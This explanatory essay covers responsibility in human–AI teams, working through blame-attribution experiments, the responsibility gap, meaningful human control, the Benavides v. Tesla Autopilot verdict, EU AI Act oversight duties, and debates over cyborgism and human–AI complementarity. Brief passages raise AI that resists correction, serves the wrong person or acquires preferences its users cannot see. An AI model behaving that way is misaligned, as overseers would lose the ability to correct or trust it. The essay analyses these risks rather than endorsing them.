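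In a second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two equally good systems. With one set to weigh errors as they did, their share of the outcome was 43%, again far above the rational 12%. With the other, set to catch almost every defect even if that meant many false alarms, their share rose to 85%, compared with a rational 73%. This supports the model's prediction that differing priorities increase the human's share.

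The students' ratings of their own responsibility closely followed their actual shares, although the ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. They also rated the responsibility of another person in the same position. The raw ratings for the other person were higher, but the questions differed, and the gap disappeared once Douer and Meyer put both sets of ratings on a common scale. The dairy paper nevertheless cites these experiments as evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves.

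These students had used the system for 100 trials, but people who judge a team after something has gone wrong often know much less about who did what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this situation, with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to the first member.

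Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. Those who judged someone else gave that person about 64 or 65 points with an AI teammate and 51 to 55 with a human one. The effect was similar for serious mistakes and for a filing error that only caused extra work. It also appeared when participants imagined being the team member, which is surprising because people usually avoid blame. But in the first experiment, they gave themselves 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one, so they still put slightly more than half on the AI.

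Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see an AI as less free to choose what it does, and so attribute the outcome more to the human. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. Neither participants' beliefs about whether the teammate had a mind nor feeling threatened by AI explained the effect. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign perceptions of autonomy.

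The studies were also not preregistered, used only imagined bank loans, and recorded what people said, not whom they would punish. The scale let participants assign responsibility only to the human or the AI. A participant who mainly blamed the bank for using a poorly tested system, or the company that built it, had no way to say so and may have moved the slider towards the human as the nearest substitute.

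Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer, since the story gave no reason to blame either member. This holds for causal responsibility, but the word "responsible" also covers duties. Someone could believe that both members contributed equally and still assign the human more responsibility, because only she had a duty to check. The results therefore don't prove that people misjudge how much each member contributed.

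They do suggest that people may assign more of the responsibility for an error to a doctor who hardly influences the orders she signs when her assistant is an AI than when it is a human colleague. Douer and Meyer recommend giving operators and their managers regular feedback on how much the human actually contributes. An easy first test would be to add a record of the human's contribution to the loan stories and see whether participants move the slider.

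## Who should answer for what the team does

Suppose an AI assistant proposes an overdose, a doctor approves it, and it harms the patient. Measuring the doctor's causal share in the overdose doesn't show whether she should answer for it, and "answer for it" can mean three things. The patient may want to know whether anyone deserves blame (*moral responsibility*), who will pay for his treatment (*legal liability*), and who will tell him what went wrong (*duty to explain*).

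A hospital may have to compensate the patient even if nobody behaved badly, and the doctor may owe him an explanation of a harm she couldn't have prevented. Payment can also take the place of an explanation. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California. The driver of a Model S died when the car, using Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot, hit a parked fire truck. The settlement is confidential and avoids a jury trial, so the public may never get an official finding about the cause.

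### Control and knowledge

Blame usually requires both control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias says a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives. A doctor who approves a dose calculated from the wrong body weight may lack the knowledge, and she lacks control over an order she learns of only after it has gone out.

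These excuses fail if it is her own fault that she needs them, for example because she switched off the assistant's warnings to save time. Philosophers often compare this to drunk driving. The driver may have been unable to control the car when he crashed, but he could have chosen not to drink.

Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation for harm it caused even when neither it nor anyone else was at fault. Criminal guilt, by contrast, usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently.

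### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap. His argument has five premises:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control or foresee.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
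3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, so its manufacturer can't predict what it will do.
4. Operators often can't supervise it either, because it has more information than they do or acts too fast.
5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's behaviour will approach the best possible average over time, but it couldn't have predicted this particular delay.

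The first premise is reasonable, but Matthias applies it too strictly. People often answer for risks they know only as rates. If a vendor knows that its assistant gets one dose in 1,000 dangerously wrong, and a hospital uses it for 200,000 orders a year, both can expect about 200 dangerous orders a year. They can't say which ones, but they know enough to decide whether to go ahead. Matthias objects, correctly, that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but nobody needs a guarantee to be responsible for taking a risk. He also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, though it may be the most important one for someone harmed by the machine.

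The case for a responsibility gap is stronger when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer might have a good excuse the first time, but not after ten similar accidents. But new systems will keep failing in new ways, so experience doesn't close the gap permanently.

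The second premise is too simple even for ordinary products. In Matthias's example, a candle's owner answers for a house fire, and its manufacturer answers if the candle explodes. But many accidents happen when people misuse a product in ways its manufacturer could easily have predicted. The user and the manufacturer may then both be at fault, even though the product worked as specified.

The third premise fits some systems better than others. If a system stops learning before release, a hospital can at least test the version it will use, but a system that keeps learning may change after the test. Most current language models have fixed internal settings between updates, which makes them easier to test than Matthias's lift. They can still surprise their developers, because nobody can try every conversation.

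The fourth premise is often true, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer, and he rejects the idea that a specialist should check each result, because the system is meant for places without one. Somebody still decided to use it there, and that person could have compared its errors with the harm of having no diagnosis.

The fifth premise may hold for society as a whole, but a hospital can refuse a particular assistant or limit it to suggestions. When society accepts a risk because everyone benefits, it can also share the cost. Matthias notes that taxes and insurance already do this for accidents that are nobody's fault. Nobody is then to blame, which is right if nobody did anything wrong, but much less acceptable if a company organized itself so that nobody inside it ever knew enough to be at fault.

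### Meaningful human control

If responsibility gaps come partly from how people design and use machines, better design could prevent some of them. This is the aim of *meaningful human control*, which means enough human involvement that a system responds to human reasons and its results can be traced to a person. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments supported the principle before anyone had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They argue that putting a human in the loop isn't enough, because that person's job might just be to press a button whenever a light comes on.

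*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, and would have behaved differently if these had been different. They illustrate it with an image classifier that separated photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an assistant might lower doses for frail patients only because it lowers them for everyone over 75. It would then miss a frail patient of 50.

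The reasons don't have to be the user's. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even when its passenger is in a hurry. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy the condition if it drives only in lanes separated from them.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that people may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

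Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where this fails. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but expect commanders to answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. In a clinic, a vendor's engineers might know that their assistant handles kidney disease badly and assume that doctors will check those orders. The doctors might know they are responsible for prescriptions but think the assistant handles kidney disease well. Patients would be unprotected even if everyone were sincere. Training the doctors could fix this, and so could a design that makes the weakness easy to notice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give users a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job properly, and give designers a duty to make that check possible.

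The account has some limits:

- **Control doesn't guarantee good goals.** A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon can satisfy both conditions. So can a doctor who uses an assistant to defraud an insurer.
- **The conditions leave room for disagreement.** Someone still has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, but it means that two inspectors could agree on all the facts and disagree about whether a hospital has control.
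- **Understanding is different from power.** The person who satisfies the tracing condition might be an engineer who can't stop an order that is about to harm someone. Good design in advance can make up for this only if she foresaw that kind of case.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also avoid an apparent responsibility gap by naming a human as responsible for a machine she can't really supervise. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator protects the technological system in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

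One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, and much of the public discussion was about these. But the automation had left them with a rare and difficult task just when the speed sensors had failed, as Bainbridge's argument would predict.

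Elish describes where blame tends to go, but that doesn't settle where it should go, since a careless operator could also claim to be a crumple zone. One useful test is whether a competent, attentive person with the same information, time and permissions would probably have prevented the harm. A doctor with four seconds for each order might pass this test even if she approved a fatal dose, because a better doctor would have missed it too. She would fail if she had four minutes and spent them on her phone.

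Misplaced blame is unfair to the operator and can make the next accident more likely. If a hospital dismisses the doctor but keeps the same assistant and the same pace of work, her replacement will probably miss the same kind of error.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which made his car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

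Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to supervise it at all times. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that the two sides mostly accepted before the trial. Several of them count against McGee:

- He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit of 45 miles per hour that the car set itself on such roads.
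- He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed.
- He knew that it was his job to react to stop signs and that the car wouldn't do it for him.

Others count against Tesla:

- The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound a warning or use its emergency brakes.
- The manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on this one.
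- In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing on Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system.

McGee also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The federal road safety regulator later found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading. But it is hard to know whether McGee would have crashed without Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he might have, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

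In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's third came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. The 33% determined only the compensation, while the punitive damages punished Tesla for its own conduct.

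Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups filed a second supporting brief, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

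The sum is also in dispute. Before the trial, both sides agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla bases the cap on only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs base it on the full $129 million, which would set the cap at $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded.

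### What the theories imply about the crash

Matthias's responsibility gap hardly appears in this case. McGee knew his duties and could have looked up. Tesla had warning signs about him and could have changed its product. Nobody needed to predict this crash to know that an inattentive driver might eventually hit something.

The case is closer to the failure of tracing in the weapon example. Tesla knew Autopilot's limits but treated supervision as the driver's job, and McGee accepted that job but overestimated the car. Tracking also failed, at least if we consider the driver and car together, because the car detected the reasons to stop but neither it nor McGee acted on them. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, examines this kind of car, in which control can pass between a driver and an automated system. The manual explained Autopilot, so a defender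 of Tesla could fairly say that McGee was in a position to understand it. But a company that sees a driver ignore 23 strikeouts has good reason to doubt that a manual is enough.

McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. McGee was pressing the accelerator, and an attentive driver would very probably have stopped. But Tesla's argument that McGee deserved *all* the blame fits Elish's pattern. The law can have a similar effect when the injured person is the driver. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and that a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states. Tesla would then have paid no compensation for the same split of fault.

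### The user in charge

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in a 2018 article that a self-driving car can act in a limited sense, but does so in collaboration with the humans in charge of it, which he calls *collaborative agency*. To find out who is responsible, one should ask who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, and whose preferences it follows. For Autopilot that is mainly McGee, and for a driverless taxi it would be the company that runs it.

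This works well when the person in charge can really supervise. But using Nyholm's questions to assign responsibility can favour a company whose product makes supervision harder. According to the regulator, Tesla's Autopilot steered well enough to encourage drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them watching. If only the driver answers for a crash, the company has less reason to fix this. Nyholm could reply that Tesla is also in charge, since it designs the software and monitors its use. That seems right, but then the driver and Tesla are both responsible, and his questions don't show how to divide responsibility between them.

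### The developer or deployer

Developers can prevent accidents that individual users can't. A driver sees only his own mistakes, while Tesla can see patterns across many drivers and change every car. A hospital that deploys an assistant has a similar advantage over a single doctor, because it sets her workload and can compare error rates across wards. Companies can also insure against losses that would ruin an individual.

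The business groups warn against taking this too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when it was made. The plaintiffs said the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. According to the brief, these features weren't standard, and the last could have caused needless braking and rear-end collisions. If companies have to pay for every misuse of a new safety feature, they may stop offering them.

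The point about braking is strong, since needless stops can easily outnumber useful ones. The argument is weaker when applied to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. The car already lowered its speed limit off the highway, so it could distinguish between roads to some extent. A feature can also be rare because the whole industry has been careless. The broader warning still matters when designing the law, because a rule that made developers pay for *all* harm would discourage useful products and could make users less careful.

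### The team as a group agent

A doctor and her AI assistant can each do a reasonable job and still cause harm through the way they work together. It may then seem natural to hold the team itself responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can itself be an agent if it forms its own judgements and goals and acts on them. A company with a board and voting rules can qualify, because its decisions may differ from what any single member wanted.

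A doctor and her AI assistant rarely have a procedure for settling their shared goals or joint funds to compensate a patient. McGee and his car were a team only while he was driving. Blaming "the team" would in practice mean blaming its human member or nobody. The idea of group agency fits the companies around the team much better. The jury held Tesla responsible as a company without having to find one engineer who had made all the important decisions.

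### The AI itself

List extends the comparison to AI in his 2021 article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. If companies can be responsible agents without being human, some AI systems might be too, under certain conditions. He suggests regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents, or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone who can bear it.

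It isn't clear what holding an AI responsible would achieve. A fine can hurt a company because the company has assets that its owners and managers care about losing. An AI assistant has no assets unless somebody gives it some. A vendor might then give its AI a small fund, call the AI responsible, and keep the rest of its own money safe. List's requirement of a liability transfer could prevent this, but a person or company would then pay, as happens now. His proposal would matter more for an AI that could understand moral criticism and change its behaviour in response, and nothing in the court's account suggests that Autopilot could do this.

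### Shared responsibility in degrees

Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, asks whether people and machines could share moral responsibility. She distinguishes two grounds for dividing it. One is ability, such as who could better foresee and influence the result. The other is an established relationship, such as that between a parent and a child. An adult usually has more responsibility than a child on both grounds, but the grounds can conflict if the child notices something the adult has missed.

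Ability and established roles also conflict in the Tesla crash. Just before the impact, the car had detected a pedestrian and McGee hadn't, so the car was more able at that moment, but McGee was the supervisor. Strasser thinks such conflicts are a reason to question the usual rule that responsibility stays with humans. She assumes that moral agency comes in degrees and that some machines can have a minimal form of it. But detecting a pedestrian is very different from understanding why it's wrong to hit one. Giving the car a share of the responsibility could also leave the victims worse off. If the jury had assigned it 20%, somebody else would still have had to pay that part of the damages.

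Sharing responsibility among people and companies avoids this problem and seems the best of these answers for the Tesla case. Both McGee and Tesla could have done something to prevent the crash, and neither one's failure excuses the other's. No formula produces exactly 67% and 33%, and another jury might have chosen 50% each, but a rough division is better than blaming only one of them.

Blame, unlike compensation, doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Strasser suggests this when she doubts that responsibility can be divided like a pizza. Tesla can be seriously to blame for how it managed drivers like McGee, even if McGee is fully to blame for taking his eyes off the road.

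The duty to explain should fall mainly on whoever holds the records. McGee could say that he had dropped his phone, but he couldn't explain why the car hadn't braked. According to Electrek, the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. It is already harder to work out who is responsible when a system is complex, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, and missing records add to the difficulty.

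### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties for "high-risk" systems in advance, whereas courts usually divide responsibility after someone has been hurt. The Act calls the company that develops a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*, so a hospital that uses a prescribing assistant would be a deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

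- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

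Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a hospital controls the data that goes into the assistant, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

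These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A prescribing assistant would probably count as a medical device. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle-safety law, so these articles wouldn't directly govern a system like Autopilot.

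The Act places these duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. This gives a doctor some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, because she can point to training or authority that the hospital failed to give her. The Act also resembles the tracing condition in requiring someone who understands the system. But liability law, not the Act, determines who must compensate an injured patient.

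The article on automation bias may achieve little by itself, because it requires a design that lets overseers stay aware of the bias, and awareness doesn't remove it. In the Pakistani trial, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the model's advice contained errors. Article 26 could do more because it covers the conditions people work in, but it doesn't explicitly mention time. A hospital could train a doctor very well, give her full authority to override the assistant, and then send her 300 orders an hour. Whether that would break the law may depend on whether regulators and courts count enough time to read each order as part of the "support" she needs.

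## Whether AI tools that amplify people make AI safer

An AI that acts for people can end up serving the wrong person or resisting correction. Another plan, called *intelligence amplification*, is to increase what people can think and do and leave the decisions to them, instead of building independent AI agents. Biological enhancement would count too, but most of the evidence so far concerns computer tools.

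### From Ashby to cyborgism

In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem consists largely of selecting the right option from many. He thought machines could amplify this power of selection, much as engines amplify muscle. Four years later the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results while computers did the routine work in between. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart instead treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as one system, and wanted to improve all of them together.

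*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces a long dispute back to Licklider and Engelbart. Licklider wanted a computer he could think with as he would with a colleague, while Engelbart wanted better tools. In 1968, Engelbart demonstrated hypertext and the computer mouse.

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Nicholas Kees and janus (a pseudonym) applied the idea to safety research and called it *cyborgism*. Most plans for speeding up this research with AI involved automated assistants, but the language models of the time lost track of long tasks and had no stable goals. Fixing these weaknesses would make the models better agents, and so more dangerous if their goals were bad. Kees and janus proposed leaving the weaknesses alone and having a human make up for them.

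Their method uses a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. In Loom, a program that janus built, the user generates several continuations of a text, picks one, edits it and generates again. The user can also return to an earlier point and try another branch. A researcher might start with a half-formed objection to a safety proposal, read a dozen continuations, discard the ten that ramble and develop the other two.

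The argument that such tools make AI safer needs four premises:

1. The human supplies all of the pair's goals.
2. She keeps steering as the tool grows stronger.
3. The pair stays competitive with independent AI agents.
4. The tools help safety research more than they help *capabilities research*, which makes AI more powerful.

If the third premise is false, most work will go to independent agents anyway. If the fourth is false, the tools may speed up the development of dangerous AI.

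### Whether the human supplies all the goals

A base model continues text without aiming at a particular outcome. Kees and janus compare using one to rolling a ball over uneven ground, where the ball's path follows strict rules but has no destination. Any consistent direction in the text would then have to come from the human.

Their critics pointed out that a model that imitates human writing can also imitate people who have goals. If a researcher asks it to continue a speech by a skilled advocate, the continuation will favor the advocate's conclusion. Training data can also introduce bias, and a researcher who picks the best of twelve biased continuations still ends up with a biased text. Kees and janus thought safety researchers could ignore the offensive things base models sometimes write, since these mainly embarrass companies. One critic replied that a model that writes as if all doctors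 were men represents the world inaccurately, which matters for research too.

The premise also covers few of today's tools, since at best it holds for base models used carefully. Developers train most widely used models further to follow instructions and finish tasks, and Kees and janus themselves warned that such training can give a model preferences that its users can't see.

Even a tool with no goals of its own amplifies the goals of its user, and users disagree. A critic of a similar proposal argued that people are so badly misaligned with one another that giving everyone more power to reason and act would lead to disaster. He thought such a plan could work only if the whole problem were aligning one human with one AI.

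A defender replied that misalignment and misuse are separate problems, and that one can solve misalignment without solving misuse. This is a fair defence of misalignment research, but it doesn't show that amplifying people makes the world safer overall, because misuse could get worse.

Whether AI tools that amplify people make AI safer probably depends on which abilities they improve. Suppose a doctor and an insurer disagree about whether a drug works. If both get tools that write more persuasive letters, each has to work harder to answer the other, and the patient gains nothing. If the tools instead help them find the trial that settles the question, the dispute ends sooner. Some supporters of cyborgism hope for the second kind of effect, because they think humanity's power is growing faster than its ability to act together. But cyborgism does not inherently favour cooperation over conflict,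 and someone who expects to win an argument has little reason to choose a tool that would settle it fairly.

### Whether the human keeps steering

One critic thought the most basic objection to cyborgism was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls a system she has become part of. A supporter replied that finding this out was the whole point of the project. Another participant in the debate expected that, in a failure, the human and machine would together acquire aims that neither had before, rather than struggle against each other.

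A more sympathetic critic said that "the human steers" captures something important but isn't always true, because the model also shapes where the text goes within every passage it writes. Janus's own experience fits this. Janus could take a text almost anywhere without writing a word, but could control only a limited number of features at once and was often surprised by the ideas that appeared.

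Roughly calculated, nearly all of the detail in the text comes from the model. A human who chooses one of 12 equally likely continuations supplies log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter, so a passage of 100 words contains around 500 bits.

A person can still steer the outcome while supplying very little information. A jury that chooses between "guilty" and "not guilty" supplies at most one bit, and that bit decides the case. The person's control depends on whether she can see the important differences between the options and foresee where each leads. If all 12 continuations of a safety argument share a mistake that the researcher can't detect, she can choose between their styles but can't avoid the mistake by picking a different one.

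Stronger tools make this harder, because their output may be longer and better than anything she could write. Some users also reported that they no longer sensed a boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text. Janus replied that seeing many continuations side by side helps, because each one looks arbitrary. That seems plausible for a story or a loose line of thought, but less so when the tool produces a single expert argument that the user can barely follow.

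The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is more optimistic. According to Tong, he treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so more of one need not mean less of the other. A digital camera measures light and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer keeps close control of the picture. But the photographer can see at once whether a picture is blurred. A flaw in a research plan may take months to appear, so a researcher gets much less feedback to correct mistakes with.

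People are also constantly tempted to hand over more of the steering. Kees and janus give the example of a missile. Better aim before launch can improve its accuracy only so far, because wind will push it off course, so the obvious next step is to install a computer that steers it in flight. Similarly, a developer could use every choice a researcher makes in Loom to train a model to choose for her.

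Models are already getting better at this kind of choice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude did better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People may choose worse than usual at such points, so the result doesn't show that Claude picks better steps in general. But it weakens the assumption that only people can direct research.

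### Whether the pair can compete

A human can slow down a fast machine. *Amdahl's law*, a formula from computing, shows by how much. If an AI takes over a fraction $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, and an AI can do 90 days' worth of it in one day. The project now takes 11 days, which is about nine times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't make the project more than ten times as fast, because the researcher's own ten days remain, whereas an agent that needs no human doesn't have this limit.

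One critic doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50%. By the formula, a limit that low means the human must still do at least two-thirds of the work. A supporter accepted that independent agents would win eventually, but replied that nobody knows how far human-steered AI can get before then.

The formula measures only speed, but a human who improves the result might be worth the wait. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To make different tasks comparable, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

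On average, the combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, an average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better member's results.

The average hides large differences:

| Kind of task | Combination compared with the better member alone |
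|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. The bottom two rows matter more for the competitiveness premise. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they were only 69% accurate. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the data. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong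 cases.

If this pattern holds, more and more tasks like the bird task will become like the hotel-review task as AI improves. On those tasks, people would go from improving the result to making it worse, even if their own ability did not change.

The benchmark is somewhat harsh because it compares each combination with whichever member turned out better. Chance can make a member look better than it is, and someone who had to choose in advance would sometimes choose wrong. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither member can do alone, where a partnership might help most.

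### Newer trials

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, and used AI agents to do the searching, reading and calculating. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
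|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better member alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row of the 2026 column is based on only 171 results, because few researchers test the AI alone. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so we can't conclude that combinations have become worse, but generative AI hasn't removed the problem. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors may remain, though errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by chance.

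Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found early signs of this, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. The evidence is still a correlation across studies, and researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks where division works well. The idea makes sense, though. If the AI is better at spotting fake reviews and the human is better at deciding what to do about them, letting the human overrule the AI about which reviews are fake makes poor use of both.

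People may also become better partners with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and suggests that human–AI teams do better when people receive both explanations and feedback on whether their decisions were right. This is a reasonable reply to the competitiveness objection, since participants in many experiments have little chance to learn when the AI tends to be wrong. But AI is improving too, and a person who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next.

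### Agreement against complementarity

An AI's good advice doesn't help a person who ignores it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* examines a conflict between the AI earning a person's trust and correcting her mistakes. In its model, a person follows her own judgement when she feels confident. When she is unsure, the probability that she takes the AI's advice depends on how often it agrees with her when she feels confident.

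Let $d$ be how often the AI disagrees with her in those confident cases. If $e_H$ and $e_{AI}$ are the human's and the AI's error rates in the cases where she is unsure, the pair's error rate in those cases is

$$(1-d)\,e_{AI} + d\,e_H$$

As an invented example, suppose a doctor errs in 40% of the cases she is unsure about. An AI that *complements* her errs in only 10% of them, but it disagrees with her in 30% of the cases she feels sure about. She therefore ignores its advice in 30% of the unsure cases, and the pair errs in 19% of them (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%). She would fully trust an AI trained to *agree* with her, but if that AI errs in 35% of the unsure cases, so does the pair. A single model has to compromise between complementing her and agreeing with her, and the paper proves that under certain conditions, the closer a model gets to perfect agreement, the more accuracy it loses with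 each further gain in agreement.

The proposed solution is to train both models and switch between them. Ideally, the doctor would see the agreeing model's advice when she is confident and the complementing model's advice when she isn't, which would cut the pair's errors in the unsure cases to 10%. Her confidence is hard to observe, so the system instead compares the agreeing model's confidence that it has predicted her answer with the complementing model's confidence that it is right. It then shows the advice of the more confident model.

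The paper tested this on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. The human decisions were simulated based on a small pilot study and were 65.1% accurate without AI.

| Type of AI | AI alone | AI with simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementing | 61.0% | 70.0% |
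| Switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

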